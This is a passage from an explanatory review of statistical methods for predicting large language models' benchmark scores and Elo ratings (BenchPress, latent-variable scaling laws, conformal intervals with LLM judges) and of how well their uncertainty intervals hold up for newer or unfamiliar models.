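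New models also tend to be stronger than old ones, and randomly hiding scores conceals this problem because the predictor can learn from models released after the target. In another test, the researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models from three known scores each. Errors were significantly smaller when they trained BenchPress on the middle third than on the oldest third. The coverage-gap theorem limits how much such a change can reduce coverage, but the limit is useful only to someone who knows how different the old and new models are.

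### Predicting models at their release date

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a more realistic test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median errors were 9.2, 4.8 and 2.6 points, respectively.

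The figure for ten known scores is too optimistic, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its reported median error of 0.5 points is the smallest error among the 11 actual predictions. The six models with fewer than 25 scores have reported errors of 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the three with the most scores, where the zeros matter least, have errors of 4.2 to 5.7.

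The middle model in the group has 34 scores. With ten revealed, its reported median is roughly the 30th percentile of the errors on its 24 hidden scores. If those errors were normally distributed, a reported median of 2.6 points would correspond to a true median of about 4.5. With five known scores, the same correction would raise the median from 4.8 points to about 5.9, and with one it would hardly change the figure. More known scores still help, but the improvement from five to ten is smaller than it appears.

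This test measured only point errors, so it provides no evidence about how often BenchPress's intervals contain a newly released model's scores, which is the coverage most users would care about.

An evaluator could get a rough answer from the same 27 models by picking one hidden score at random from each and recording the prediction error. The 26th smallest of the 27 errors would be the half-width of a 90% interval for a randomly chosen score of the next model. The guarantee would still require the next model to be exchangeable with these 27.

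### Predicting large models from their smaller siblings

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and amount of training data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) use one in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* to predict benchmark scores without running the target model. They fitted it to 285 open models from 170 families, with scores on up to 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A family is a group of models with similar designs and training data, such as the different sizes of Llama 3. Fine-tuned versions count as separate families.

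The formula gives each model four hidden skills, which roughly correspond to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill is the sum of a level shared by the model's family and an effect of the model's size and training data. A benchmark's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as a weighted sum of the skills increases. The curve starts at the score expected from guessing, and actual scores vary around the curve according to a beta distribution.

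To build a 95% interval, the researchers repeat three random draws many times:

1. Draw values for the formula's parameters from their estimated distribution.
2. Draw the family's skill levels from the values that are plausible given its known scores.
3. Draw a benchmark score from the resulting beta distribution.

The interval is the middle 95% of the simulated scores. Unlike a conformal interval, it doesn't use errors on held-out models to set its width, so its coverage depends on whether the formula is right. The theory behind the first draw also requires a large number of families.

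Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on ten withheld models, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B. They kept smaller members of the same families in the training data but removed models derived from the target model. They report that nearly all of the intervals contained the observed scores.

This is encouraging but imprecise. Ten models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 intervals, of which six should miss the measured score if coverage is exactly 95%. The ten models also come from only six lineages, because several are fine-tuned versions of others in the set, so their errors are probably related.

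Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were much wider. Performance on these two benchmarks doesn't rise steadily with model size. Cai and colleagues attribute the width mainly to variation of scores around the curve, not to uncertainty about the curve's parameters. More data of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow the intervals.

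The test shows how well the method extrapolates to a larger model in a known family. For a family with no known scores, the second draw would have to cover the whole range of skill levels across families, so the intervals would be much wider. The method also requires a model's size, which many leading developers keep secret. Only 25 of the 84 models in BenchPress's table have a disclosed size.

### Conformal intervals for Elo ratings

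The most informative coverage tests use LMArena's Elo ratings, which come from human votes between pairs of answers. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) used language models to judge answers instead and predicted the ratings that human votes would produce. They tested eight judges on 55 models, with about 25,000 comparisons per judge.

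A "hard" verdict from the judge records only a win, tie or loss. A "soft" verdict converts the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers into a probability of winning, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. Across the judges, the average error in predicting a model's human rating fell from 45.9 Elo points with hard verdicts to 17.9 with soft ones.

In each of five random splits, Kargi and Salinas used 27 models to set the interval width and the other 28 to test coverage. They divided each model's absolute rating error by a bootstrap estimate of its standard error. For a 90% interval, the cutoff is the 26th smallest of the 27 ratios. A new model's interval extends that many standard errors above and below its predicted rating. If the models are exchangeable, the expected coverage is 26/28, or 92.9%.

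| Test of 90% intervals | Coverage, hard verdicts | Coverage, soft verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of the 55 models (range over eight judges) | 88.6% to 97.9% | 92.1% to 96.4% |
| Models that appeared later (newer LMArena data) | 77.8% | 93.0% |
| Cutoff reused on newer LMArena data | Not reported | 71.2% |
| Cutoff reused on French-language data | Not reported | 82.4% |

On random splits, both versions had coverage close to or above the target. The inaccuracy of the hard ratings only made the intervals wider. The median interval was 132 to 261 Elo points wide with hard verdicts, depending on the judge, and 74 to 143 with soft ones.

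The order of release made a larger difference. In a newer set of LMArena data, Kargi and Salinas set the cutoff using only models released before a given date and tested it on later ones. The hard version's coverage fell to 77.8%, probably because its errors depend on a model's strength. In the original data, it underrated the weakest quarter of the models by 61 points on average and overrated the strongest quarter by 40. If later models are stronger, the errors for earlier models are a poor guide to how large the errors for later ones will be.

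The soft version had much less of this bias, and its coverage was 93.0%. This is the best evidence so far that such intervals can work for new models, but it covers a short period. The three cutoff dates were all in May 2025, and each left only 20 to 27 later models to test.

Moving to different data reduced coverage the most. When the researchers reused the cutoff from the original data on the newer LMArena data and on votes from ComparIA, a French-language service, coverage averaged over five judges fell to 71.2% and 82.4%, respectively. Calculating a new cutoff from models in the new data raised coverage to 94.0% and 94.6%, but this requires human ratings for some of those models.

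The intervals for the newer LMArena data had coverage almost 19 percentage points below the target, but point errors alone would not have revealed this. Reusing the original conversion from judge scores to probabilities, instead of fitting a new one, increased the average rating error by less than one Elo point in either data set. BenchPress's intervals could have the same problem with new models, and its release-date test would not detect it.

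### Models unlike those already tested

All three methods learn from earlier models, so they are least reliable for a model that resembles none of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict such a model's scores. They cite a similar finding from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, in which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied methods that predict a benchmark's full score from a few of its items. Those predictions were reliable only if the new model performed similarly to the models used to fit the predictor. The same limitation applies to the reduced suites that Yauney and colleagues tested.

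BenchPress's risk model looks for unfamiliar models by measuring how closely the target's known scores correlate with those of its nearest match. This correlation can mislead when the two models share only a few benchmarks. Correlations between benchmarks have the same problem. In the table, a test of professional work and an unrelated test of web searching have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five were leading models, and the strongest overall tended to do best on both tests.

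Testing the model on a small random sample of the missing benchmark's items avoids this problem, because the resulting interval's validity depends only on the random draw. By the normal approximation, about 31 random items give a 90% interval of ±13.5 points for a score near 70%, the same width as BenchPress's typical 90% interval. For a score near 50%, about 37 items give that width.

BenchPress compares better with random sampling where its evidence is strong. In the 20% of cells with the lowest predicted risk, its median error is 1.8 points. For a score near 70%, a random sample would need about 285 items to match that, more than many benchmarks contain. Prediction can therefore save the most work on familiar models and well-covered benchmarks. Even a few dozen real results may be more trustworthy than a prediction for an unfamiliar model.
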